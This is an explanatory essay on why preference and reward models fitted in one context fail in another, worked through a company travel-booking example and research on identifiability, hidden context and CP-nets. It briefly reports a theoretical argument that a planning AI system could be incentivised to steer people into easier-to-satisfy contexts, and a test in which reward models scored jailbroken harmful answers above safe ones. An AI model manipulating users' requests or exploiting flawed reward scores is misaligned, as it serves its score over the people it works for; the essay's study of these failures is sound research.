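# Why preference models fail outside the context their data came from

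## Preference models and the contexts they are fitted in

A preference model is fitted to people's choices and predicts which of several options a person or group prefers. Online shops use such models to order search results, transport planners use them to forecast who would ride a new railway line, and AI developers use them to train chatbots. People usually make the choices in one setting, and the model is then used in another. It is sometimes less accurate in the new setting, which can be hard to notice because it still produces predictions.

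The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", which makes it a state of mind, whereas a choice is an action. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested that his field define preference by choice and drop the mental part, but most economists have not gone that far. One reason to keep the two separate is that people also choose out of habit, tradition or duty. For example, an employee's choice of the airline on the company's approved list may be better evidence about the company than about the employee.

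### Choice data

Choice data record what people picked and what they could have picked instead. The simplest record is a pair, one option chosen and one passed over. A choice from a longer menu yields several comparisons, because under the simplest definition of revealed preference the chosen option counts as at least as good as every other option on the menu. Booking one of five listed flights, for example, yields four comparisons.

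Suppose a company gives its employees a program that proposes flights and hotels. The program records which proposals employees book for work trips, which the employer pays for. A preference model fitted to those bookings predicts new work bookings well. The company then lets employees use the same program for family holidays, which they pay for themselves. Work trips are the source context, where the data came from, and holidays are the deployment context, where the model is used. Transfer means that the model stays accurate in a deployment context that differs from its source context.

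### A score and a rule

One way to build the model is to give every option a number and rank options by it. This is a utility-based representation. Its most common form is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If options i and j have scores u_i and u_j, then

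$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the probability of choosing either is one half. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. The model therefore allows for inconsistent choices and assumes they become less common as the gap widens.

With a separate score for each option, the model has no score for a flight that nobody has yet compared with anything. To cover new options, the modeller computes the score from features such as fare, duration and number of connections. The simplest version is linear, u(x) = w · x, where x lists an option's features and w lists their weights. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

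$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_{\text{chosen}} - x_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on differences between features. Each time an employee takes an expensive direct flight over a cheap connecting one, the fitted weight on directness rises and the weight on low fares falls. The ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate, such as how much extra fare an hour saved is worth. In the work bookings, the employer pays the fare.

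Giving each option a single score also rules out some patterns of preference. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock–paper–scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. Ten options have 45 pairwise probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model represents them with nine free parameters. This compression lets the model learn from little data, but it also assumes that people's preferences fit this simpler structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends interpreting the model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process.

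The other way to build a preference model is to write rules, which gives a logic-based representation. One rule for the travel assistant might be that a traveller with a meeting on the day of arrival prefers a direct flight to a connecting one, other things equal. An analyst can get such rules by asking travellers or by searching for rules that fit past bookings.

A preference rule needs a convention for everything it leaves unmentioned, and "other things equal" supplies one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat. That could mean preferring a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog or, for someone who already owns a cat, preferring both animals to the cat alone. With "other things equal", the flight rule applies only to pairs of flights that are otherwise the same, including in fare and departure time, so it doesn't rank a direct flight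 against a connecting one at half the price.

Unlike a score, which ranks every pair of options, a rule leaves many pairs unranked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) count this as an advantage of formats such as CP-nets (graphs of conditional preference statements), because people sometimes have no settled preference between two options. They concede that a bare list of comparisons would take up a lot of space and give almost no guidance in a new situation. Any usable format therefore has to be more compact than a list, which requires assumptions about cases that nobody recorded.

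### What changes between source and deployment

Context is everything about a choice besides the options' own features: the menu (the set of available options), the wording, who chooses, the stakes, the task and the time. Changing the menu alone can reverse a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. In another, a visitor who would happily stay for tea leaves in a hurry when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the host from the menu.

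A defender of stable preferences can reply that these examples misdescribe the options. "The last apple" and "an apple with an orange beside it" are different options, and Erna ranks them consistently. The reply works, but it requires the modeller to know in advance which details of the situation belong in the description of an option.

A deployment context can differ from a source context in three ways, and each harms a model differently. The mildest is covariate shift, in which new options appear but preferences stay the same. Holiday searches, for example, return charter flights, ferries and apartments with kitchens, none of which appeared among the work bookings. The linear formula still produces a score for a ferry, and the score is right if travellers trade off time and comfort at sea as they do in the air.

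Preferences over the same options can also change. Suppose there are two flights on a Friday evening, one direct and expensive, the other cheap with a connection. An employee who books the direct flight for work may well take the connection when paying for a family of four. Weights fitted to the employee's work bookings would then predict the wrong flight.

Erna's defender can also reply here that whether the preference has changed depends on the model's feature. If the feature is the fare, the preference has changed, but if it is the cost to the traveller, the preference may have been the same all along and only the options are new. Both descriptions fit the facts. The second looks more hopeful for transfer, but the cost to the traveller was zero on every trip in the work bookings, so those bookings provide no evidence of how that cost affects choices.

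The remaining change is in how the question is asked. The options and the traveller's circumstances stay the same, but a chat window replaces a booking screen, or a rating out of 100 replaces a choice between two hotels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that this matters for AI training data, based on a reanalysis of two datasets of human ratings. In one of them, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers selected three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a rephrased version of it.

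A person's rating can change even when the exchange is the same. In the other dataset, PRISM, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected that case and 43 others because the scores disagreed, so it shows that such swings happen but not how often. The three pairs of requests are also a small sample. Still, a model fitted to ratings like these would partly learn the phrasing.

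Ghafouri and colleagues accept treating the swings as noise when people assemble a judgement on the spot from real considerations. On this view, a person who picks A over B in three-quarters of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula can represent. The researchers reject this view where there is no opinion behind the answer, or where the answer follows the wording. Their main evidence is that the errors don't cancel. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether removing these raters would improve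 a model trained on the ratings.

The move from work trips to holidays involves all three changes at once, and a drop in accuracy does not show which of them caused it. Each change needs a different remedy. If the options are new, the model needs comparisons that include them. If preferences have changed, it needs data from people who are paying for their own trips. If the problem is the question people were asked, collecting more answers to it won't help.

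### When the system makes its own options

So far the airlines and hotels have supplied the options. Now suppose that the assistant composes whole itineraries, and its developer trains it to produce the ones the preference model scores highest. These new options are not a random sample. An itinerary can score highly because travellers would like it or because the model scores it too high, and training favours both kinds equally. If employees often booked airport hotels because of early meetings, the model may have given a high weight to being near an airport, and the trained assistant will then build family holidays around airport hotels. Even an assistant that only plans work trips will drift towards itineraries unlike any that employees have booked, and the model may score those too high as well.

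An obvious fix is to make the score depend on context, so that the same hotel gets one score for work and another for leisure. Tan and colleagues think this may well be adequate for systems of limited scope. But they argue that it also gives a system that plans across contexts and adds up its scores over time an incentive to steer people into whichever context scores best, for example by persuading them to make requests that are easier to satisfy. This argument is theoretical, and it does not apply to a program that answers one request and stops.

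### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking that a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. The two are easy to confuse when a model performs well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes both definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a planned standard on testing AI, only validation requires the evaluator to know the use case and the context. The terms are not fully settled for AI, and NIST was still inviting comments on how to define them when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft in August.

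Verifying a preference model means checking that it passes a stated test, while validating it means establishing that it represents what people prefer where it is used. The usual test is held-out accuracy, for which the developer sets aside some source comparisons during fitting and counts how many the model predicts correctly. The travel model could score almost perfectly on this test and still be useless for holidays, since every comparison in the test comes from a trip that the employer paid for. Transfer accuracy, the share of comparisons from a different context that the model predicts correctly without further training, is directly relevant to validation. NIST's risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, also says that accuracy should be measured on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

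*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2020) describes a test in which a person checks, with very few questions, whether a system's behaviour fits that person's values. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to cover infinitely many environments. This guarantee is strong, but it holds only for the one set of values being tested. If those are the values of an employee spending the company's money, a pass doesn't show that the system's behaviour fits the same person's values on holiday.

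### Language models

Developers use preference models to train language models. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a preference model, called a reward model, to score responses. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. The reward model usually takes the Bradley–Terry form, with a neural network in place of the linear score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) points out that the reward model only has to put responses in the right order. But it has to do this for responses that the language model will write after training, which no annotator has compared.

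The annotators also answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Tan and colleagues infer that reward models can guide behaviour within the context of that question but are unlikely to generalise beyond it. Experiments have begun to support this inference. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports reward models that look successful on their source data but fail on other preference datasets. Tan and colleagues consider a single score reasonable in narrow contexts where people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, solving maths homework and planning travel. The case of the company's assistant suggests that even travel planning is too broad, because a change in who pays makes it a different context.

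## What choice data leave undetermined in a utility function

When the company's travel model moves from work trips to holidays, it can fail because the work bookings never settled its weights, or because the travellers' preferences have changed. A small numerical example separates the two. Suppose every flight on the work routes follows one price rule, price = 500 − 100 × hours, so that a two-hour flight costs 300 euros and a four-hour flight costs 100. The score is linear, with a weight a on price and a weight b on time:

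$$u = -a \cdot \text{price} - b \cdot \text{hours} = -500a + (100a - b) \cdot \text{hours}$$

The term −500a is the same for every flight, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. The bookings therefore depend on the weights only through 100a − b. If this is −0.5, each extra hour lowers the score by half a point. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it uniquely. Here 100a − b is identifiable, but a and b individually are not.

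The table shows three pairs of weights that fit the work bookings equally well, and a holidaymaker's different weights. Each percentage is the chance of choosing the faster, more expensive flight over one that costs 100 euros and takes four hours.

| Traveller | a | b | 300 euros, 2 hours | 300 euros, 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work fit 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Work fit 2 | 0.005 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
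| Work fit 3 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 73% | 18% |
| Holidaymaker | 0.02 | 0.5 | 5% | 3% |

The three fits describe quite different people. The first person ignores price, the second would pay 200 euros to save an hour, and the third would pay 125. The fits make the same predictions for every flight that obeys the price rule, so they have the same held-out accuracy on work bookings. Their predictions differ for the three-hour flight at 300 euros, which costs 100 euros more than the rule allows.

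Fitting software will return a single pair anyway, and which one depends on how it breaks ties. A common method picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared weights. With prices in euros, it returns a = −0.005 and b close to zero, which describes a traveller who prefers higher prices, and it predicts a 73% probability of choosing the three-hour flight. If the developer records prices in hundreds of euros instead, the same method predicts 68%. A sensible developer would rule out negative price weights, but that still allows any probability from just above zero to 62%.

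A few bookings of a different kind would determine a and b, whereas more of the same kind would not. If employees also chose between a three-hour and a four-hour flight at the same price, the share taking the shorter one would be 62%, 73% or 92% under the three fits, so observing that share would determine b and therefore a. Bookings on a second route with its own rule, such as price = 400 − 50 × hours, would also work, because they fix 50a − b and so provide a second equation for the two unknowns. This assumes that the linear formula is right and that people apply the same weights on both routes.

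The work fits fail for a different reason with the holidaymaker, whose preferences have changed. Offered a two-hour flight for 300 euros or a four-hour flight for 100 euros, this person takes the faster one 5% of the time, while all three work fits predict 73%. Both flights obey the price rule, so the work data cover them, and more work bookings would only make the developer more certain of the wrong number. A modest sample of holiday bookings would expose the error, because 100a − b is +1.5 for this traveller. But if the holiday flights also followed the price rule, even unlimited holiday bookings would not separate a from b.

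### When the ambiguity matters

Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, an assistant that only ranks flights obeying the price rule can use any of the three work fits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a general test. It treats a data source as a function f, which takes a person's true reward function (the score the person gives to each step of a task) and returns an unlimited amount of the data that person would produce. Two reward functions belong to the same group if f returns the same data for both. A learner that fits the data perfectly can end up with any reward function in the same group as the true one.

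The use to which someone puts the learned reward is a second function, g. It might return the best flight on a list, or the best policy for a robot, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The use tolerates the ambiguity if, for every pair of reward functions,

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In the travel example, f returns 100a − b. Ranking flights on the price rule passes the test, and ranking charter flights fails it. So whether choice data are good enough depends on what the model is for, and a developer can often tell before collecting any data. Skalse and colleagues also prove a general version of the two-route remedy. If each of two data sources settles something the other leaves open, together they leave less ambiguity than either alone.

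Most of their results concern tasks with many steps. An agent moves between states by taking actions, chance partly decides where each action leads, and each step earns a reward, with later rewards discounted. A trajectory is one complete course of events. Suppose people choose between trajectories by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to total discounted reward. If they can compare fragments of any length, unlimited comparisons fix the reward of every possible step. If they compare only whole trajectories from the start, different rewards can produce the same choices. Shifting reward between earlier and later steps doesn't affect choices if it changes every trajectory's total by the same amount, and steps that the agent can never reach can have any reward.

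Perfectly consistent choices can reveal less about a utility function than noisy ones. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, the share of choices favouring the better option shows how much better it is. Perfectly consistent choices show only the order of the options, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing that someone prefers arriving on time to arriving an hour late, and an hour late to eight hours late, doesn't settle whether they would accept a certain one-hour delay to avoid a 10% risk of an eight-hour one. Skalse and colleagues find that, in some environments, noiseless comparisons of fragments are insufficient for working out the best policy. Several other sources are sufficient if the environment stays the same, including noisy comparisons and observed behaviour. They add that the advantage of noise depends heavily on its exact form and on unlimited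 data, and data from real annotators meet neither condition.

### Changing the odds

Two utility functions that predict the same choices in one environment can predict different choices in another. For example, a tight flight connection might work half the time in summer, and a traveller who misses it spends the night at an airport hotel. The alternative is a safe itinerary with a utility of 0. One traveller assigns +3 to making the connection and −1 to missing it. Another, who has no plans for the evening and likes the hotel, assigns +1 to either outcome. The tight connection has an expected utility of 1 for both, so they book it equally often. In winter the connection works only 10% of the time. Its expected utility for the first traveller falls to 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, which is worse than the safe itinerary, but for the second it is still 1. Because their summer bookings look the same,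 a model fitted to those bookings cannot predict which of them will switch.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. They define S′-redistribution as a change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose that no such change affects the data when the averages are computed with the source environment's probabilities. If the probabilities in the deployment environment differ for even one action, then some reward functions that fit the data equally well will disagree about which policies are best. On Skalse and Abate's scale, which runs from 0 for reward functions that rank all policies identically to 1 for the greatest possible difference, the equally good fits always include pairs at distance 1.

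A tiny change in the odds is enough because the theorem puts no limit on the size of rewards. A third traveller who gives +101 to making the connection and −99 to missing it also averages 1 when the odds are even, but averages −1 when the chance of making it drops to 49%.

The obvious objection to the theorem is that few people care that much about a connection. The two outcomes are only four points apart for the first traveller, so changing the odds by one percentage point moves the average by just 0.04. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every conceivable reward function, but it doesn't estimate how often transfer fails for ordinary ones. Skalse and Abate point out that it no longer applies if the reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on what happens next. But that restriction helps only if it is true of the person, and most travellers care whether they make the connection.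 Skalse and Abate also sketch a version in which the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards, which could support a guarantee that holds with high probability.

They prove a companion result about patience. Suppose a booking brings an extra reward of 90 now and an extra cost of 100 one period later. For someone who values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. For a planner that uses a factor of 0.8, they add up to 90 − 80 = +10, and for one that uses 0.95, they add up to 90 − 95 = −5. Increasing both amounts in the same ratio can reverse the planner's choice without changing the person's. A reward learned from people with one degree of patience may therefore produce wrong choices in a system that plans with another.

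### Which data sources the theorem covers

Skalse and Abate's theorem about changed odds covers the three standard models of behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what someone does. The first model assumes the person always takes a best action. The second, called Boltzmann-rational, assumes better actions are more likely, by a formula like Bradley–Terry's. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes the person balances reward against keeping behaviour as random as possible. The theorem also covers anything calculated from the average long-run value of each action, because S′-redistribution does not change those averages.

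Unlike the data listed above, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories or fragments do change under S′-redistribution, according to the catalogue of Skalse and colleagues. The person comparing trajectories sees how things turned out. When shown one trip in which the connection worked and one in which it didn't, the first traveller picks the trip with the working connection 98% of the time, and the second picks it half the time. A few dozen comparisons would distinguish the two travellers, who could not be told apart by their bookings. The catalogue does not settle whether noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories also change under S′-redistribution.

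The theorem applies more naturally to the company's booking records than to the data used to train chatbots, because an employee books a connection before knowing whether it will work, while an annotator reads two finished responses.

Comparisons are still not safe to transfer, even though they escape this theorem. They do not constrain the reward of unreachable steps at all, and a new environment may make some of those steps reachable. Part of the problem with patience also remains. The companion theorem, as stated, does not cover comparisons of whole trajectories, because it requires a data source that misses more kinds of change than they do. But the change in the example with 90 and 100 leaves every total the same for a person with a factor of 0.9, so that person's comparisons would not detect it either. All of this assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula.

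### Conditions for predicting unseen choices

The discussion so far has assumed that the people making the choices are interchangeable and that their preferences are unrelated to what they see. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, drop both assumptions. They treat preference data like a medical study in which the treatment is the prompt and the two responses a person sees, and the outcome is the person's choice. They aim to predict what people would choose if shown any other pair. They list conditions that together make this possible, and each has a counterpart in the travel example.

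Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one this person would make whenever faced with this pair of flights. If it holds, the developer can treat a booking as the person's answer to a hypothetical question about which of the two they would choose. It fails if a secretary made the booking, or if the choice also depended on which other flights were available.

The next condition is that no unobserved confounder influences both which options a person sees and which they prefer. When this holds, the people who saw a pair of options can stand in for everyone else. Suppose half the staff are senior, and seniors choose direct flights 90% of the time and juniors 40%. If the program offered direct flights to everyone, 65% would take them. But if seniors make up 80% of the people who see the offer, 80% of the recorded choices will be direct flights. More records like these would not remove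 the 15-point error. If the confounder is something the developer can record, such as seniority, the remedy is to make a separate prediction for each group.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think this condition often fails for chatbots because the users who write the prompts also judge the responses. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer detailed answers anyway. A reward model trained on the experts' choices may learn that people like jargon.

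Overlap requires that every relevant combination of features can occur in the data and, if the developer is predicting by group, that it can occur for each group. Without overlap, the data contain no answers to some questions. The price rule breaks overlap, since no work flight is both slow and expensive. If consistency, the absence of confounding and overlap all hold, the observed share choosing each option equals the share that would choose it if everyone saw the pair. Applying the inverse of the logistic function to that share gives the difference between the two options' scores. The scores themselves remain unknown, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no comparison, but the differences are enough to rank the responses.

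This form of overlap can't hold for text, because annotators will only ever see a tiny fraction of possible responses. Latent sufficiency avoids this problem by assuming that a limited set of features, such as accuracy and tone, contains everything about a text that affects its score. Overlap then needs to hold only for combinations of features, and a model can score a new response from old responses that share its features. Using the linear formula for flights to score a ferry relies on the same assumption.

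Adding the traveller's own cost to the company's model would help with latent sufficiency but violate the overlap condition, because that cost never varied on work trips.

A change of context does not always make a preference model fail. If paying for their own tickets lowered people's scores for all flights by the same amount, every comparison between flights would have the same result. The model fails when context interacts with the features of the options, as it does here, where who pays changes how much weight people give to price. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect that language models will usually face such interactions. For instance, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a reward model cannot learn one ideal length and apply it to both tasks.

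Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The two routes with different price rules together identify both weights, even though neither route has overlap. Meeting the conditions may also not be enough in practice. If price and time are strongly but imperfectly correlated, the weights are identifiable, but estimating them well may take far more data than anyone has, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments show losses at moderate correlations. A developer also cannot confirm from the choices alone that there is no hidden confounder.

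Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prefer to address this by changing how developers collect data. Randomising who sees which options removes confounding, and developers can deliberately include rare combinations. The company could show randomly chosen employees some flights at unusual prices. That would separate a from b, but all the employees in the experiment would still be spending the company's money.

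### Pooling different people

Even with random assignment, a developer who fits one utility function to many people has to combine their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes how the standard method does this. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the chooser's identity, income or mood, or the instructions an annotator received.

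Suppose the company's flights leave in the morning, at midday or in the evening. Sixty per cent of travellers prefer morning to midday and midday to evening. The other 40% take children to school first, and prefer midday to evening and evening to morning. The program does not record who has children. In the pooled data, morning beats midday 60 to 40 and beats evening 60 to 40, while midday beats evening 100 to 0.

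A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares ranks midday first and gives it a 58% chance of beating morning, although 60% of the travellers chose morning over midday. This happens because the best fit matches each option's total predicted wins, across all its opponents, to its total observed wins. The option with the most wins overall therefore gets the highest score. That option is midday, which wins 70% of its comparisons on average, compared with 60% for morning and 20% for evening.

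The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options in Borda order if the data contain every pair equally often. The result holds for unlimited data and a model that can give each option any score.

If the company had never offered evening flights, the data would only compare morning with midday, and the same travellers would have produced a model that ranks morning first. This matters for transfer because the model's ranking of two options depends on which other options the source context included, even though every person in the example has stable preferences. The ranking also depends on the mix of people. Work trips in term time and holidays in August have different shares of parents, and the model has no input for that difference.

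The Borda count also ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point each from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Including it would then produce an average gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving it out.

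This limits the encouraging result about noisy comparisons. In pooled data, a 60–40 split can come from 60 people who slightly prefer A and 40 who badly need B, so it need not reflect a mild preference for A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the average utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that the standard method does recover it if the variation caused by hidden context is independent across options, follows the same distribution for each, and is reasonably well behaved. That is plausible for random lapses of attention, but much less so for the Pell Grant, where income greatly affects the value of one piece of information and hardly affects the value of most others.

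People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the travellers who like mornings pretended to prefer evening to midday, midday's average would fall from 70% to 40% and morning would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that at least detects hidden context. It learns a range of scores for each option, and the range widens where people disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On the combined data, without labels showing which criterion was used, one version of the method attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context, compared with 11% on the helpfulness data alone and 23% on the harmlessness data alone.

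They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of their method, which judged each response by the low end of its range of scores, did so for 13%. That version's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the standard model. The method can work without anyone having recorded the hidden context, though it doesn't reveal what that context is.

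### A test that covers infinitely many environments

The proof behind Brown and colleagues' alignment test shows what a guarantee across infinitely many environments requires. The tester has a reward function that gives every state a value, rescaled so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. The tester then builds two artificial environments where the agent can either stay in its current state or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst.

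Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the tester, with a tolerance of 0.05. In the first environment the gamble pays off with probability 0.55, so an agent that shares the tester's values should stay. In the second it pays off with probability 0.65, so the agent should gamble. An agent that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. Each environment sets the odds separately for every state, so two environments are enough to check every state. If the agent chooses correctly in all of them, its reward function is close to the tester's everywhere, and Brown and colleagues prove that two close reward functions lead to similarly good behaviour whatever the actions and the odds.

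The test's two queries can require many answers because each asks for the agent's entire policy. With 1,000 states, the tester needs nearly 2,000 answers. The tolerance must also shrink as the agent looks further ahead. To keep the total loss below ε, the values must match to within ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. For a loss of at most 1, that means 0.05 when γ is 0.9 and 0.005 when it is 0.99. A fixed tolerance is therefore tight enough only for discount factors up to some limit.

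Skalse and Abate's theorem about changed odds does not apply to the guarantee because the guarantee makes stronger assumptions. Rewards are attached to states, so they cannot be shifted between the outcomes of an action, and the tester chooses the odds rather than taking them from the source environment. The agent must also be rational, meaning that it acts optimally for a single reward function in the test and everywhere else. Brown and colleagues show that without this assumption, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. For example, an agent that picks at random between a right and a wrong action still passes a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts.

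The theorem assumes that all the environments share the same states and the same reward function, and a new context breaks that assumption. Actions, odds and starting points can vary freely, so an assistant certified for work trips would remain certified if airlines changed their timetables or connections became less reliable. A ferry, however, is a new state that the test does not cover. A change of payer may leave the states the same, but it changes the tester's reward function. The tester could include the payer in the description of each state and test the holiday states as well, but would first need to know what those states are worth to the traveller.

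The theorem assumes that the tester can write the reward function down, but most people can only answer questions about their preferences. Brown and colleagues also built tests from such answers, for a simulated driving task. The best tests classified every agent correctly when the people were simulated, but accuracy was 72% in a pilot study with real human preferences. A company that fitted its reward function to work bookings could choose any of the three pairs of weights in the table, and would then certify assistants that agree with its choice.

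## What logical rules can say about contexts nobody observed

The travel model's weights give every flight a score, including flights unlike any in the data, but rules can leave such cases undecided. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) sets out a much-studied format for preference rules. A CP-net starts with a list of variables, such as the route (direct or connecting) and the luggage (a checked bag or hand luggage). For each variable, the person names its parents, which are the other variables that can change which of its values the person prefers. Each variable has a preference table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. Each row ranks the variable's own values, assuming everything else stays the same.

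A net for the company's travellers might contain these rows:

| Variable | Parent | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Who pays | Employer pays | Direct over connecting |
| Route | Who pays | Traveller pays | No data |
| Luggage | Route | Direct | Checked bag over hand luggage |
| Luggage | Route | Connecting | Hand luggage over checked bag |

The luggage rows reflect the risk that a checked bag misses the connection. The assistant can't change who pays, so it treats that variable as fixed and looks for the best combination of the others.

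One outcome beats another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second up to the first. Each flip changes one variable to a value that its table ranks higher, given its parents' current values. When the employer pays, the worst outcome is a connecting flight with a checked bag. Switching to hand luggage improves it, because the flight is connecting. Switching to a direct flight improves it again, and then checking the bag improves it once more, because the flight is now direct. This chain puts all four outcomes in order, although no single rule compares the first with the last. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if a net has no cycles, these chains capture every comparison that follows from the rules. If no chain leads from one outcome up to another, some complete ranking obeys every rule and puts the first above the second.

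The chain also gives the route priority over the luggage. The net ranks a direct flight with hand luggage, which breaks the luggage rule, above a connecting flight with hand luggage, which breaks the route rule. Nobody stated this priority, but it follows from reading every row as "other things equal". A modeller who only meant that the luggage should suit the route has therefore also represented the traveller as caring more about the route.

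Many pairs of outcomes stay unranked. Suppose the net also includes departure time, with morning preferred to evening regardless of the other variables. No chain of improvements connects a direct evening flight with a connecting morning flight, because switching in either direction worsens the route or the time. A net with two independent yes-or-no variables ranks five of the six possible pairs of outcomes, but a net with ten ranks only about 11%.

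### The empty row

Every work booking falls under "employer pays", so the other row of the route table is empty. For a holiday, the net therefore does not rank direct flights against connecting ones. It still rules out a direct flight with hand luggage and a connecting flight with a checked bag, which leaves two candidates. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same result for a diner who has never said which wine goes with fish soup.

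This useful gap exists only because the modeller made "who pays" a parent of the route. Without that variable, the same bookings would produce a route table with a single row, direct over connecting, that applied to every trip. The net would recommend the direct flight to a family of four, with nothing to mark the recommendation as a guess. Leaving out a parent amounts to claiming that it makes no difference, and the modeller cannot test that claim with bookings that all have the same payer.

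The luggage table already contains this mistake. Many airlines charge for checked bags, so who pays probably affects the choice of luggage too, but the table has no row for it. The net therefore recommends a checked bag with the direct flight on both holidays and work trips.

Making every variable a parent of every later one would avoid such omissions, but the tables would become very long. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) measures the complexity of these nets with the VC dimension, the largest number of comparisons for which every combination of answers fits some net. It indicates how much data a learner needs. For ten yes-or-no variables, it is 1,023 with no limit on parents, while the paper's formula gives a minimum of 19 with at most one parent each. Favouring few parents therefore reduces the data a learner needs,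 but the learner will then drop any variable that never varied in the data, because that variable improves no prediction.

The algorithms that Alanazi and colleagues propose learn from answers to questions about pairs of options that differ in one variable. One question could be whether the traveller, when paying, prefers the direct or the connecting flight, with the same luggage and departure time. The answer would fill the empty row. But the questions can only cover variables on the algorithm's list.

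### Predicting from reasons

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a theory of when past choices support predictions in new contexts. They assume that people choosing between options consider only some of the options' properties. An explanation of someone's choices has two parts. One is a function M, which lists the properties that matter to the person in each context. The other is a ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties of option x in context K, the person perceives x as

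$$x_K = P(x, K) \cap M(K)$$

and chooses the option whose perceived bundle ranks highest. Two contexts with the same properties of their own, such as the same payer, must have the same M. A modeller therefore can't explain away an awkward choice by saying that the person's motives changed, unless something about the context changed as well.

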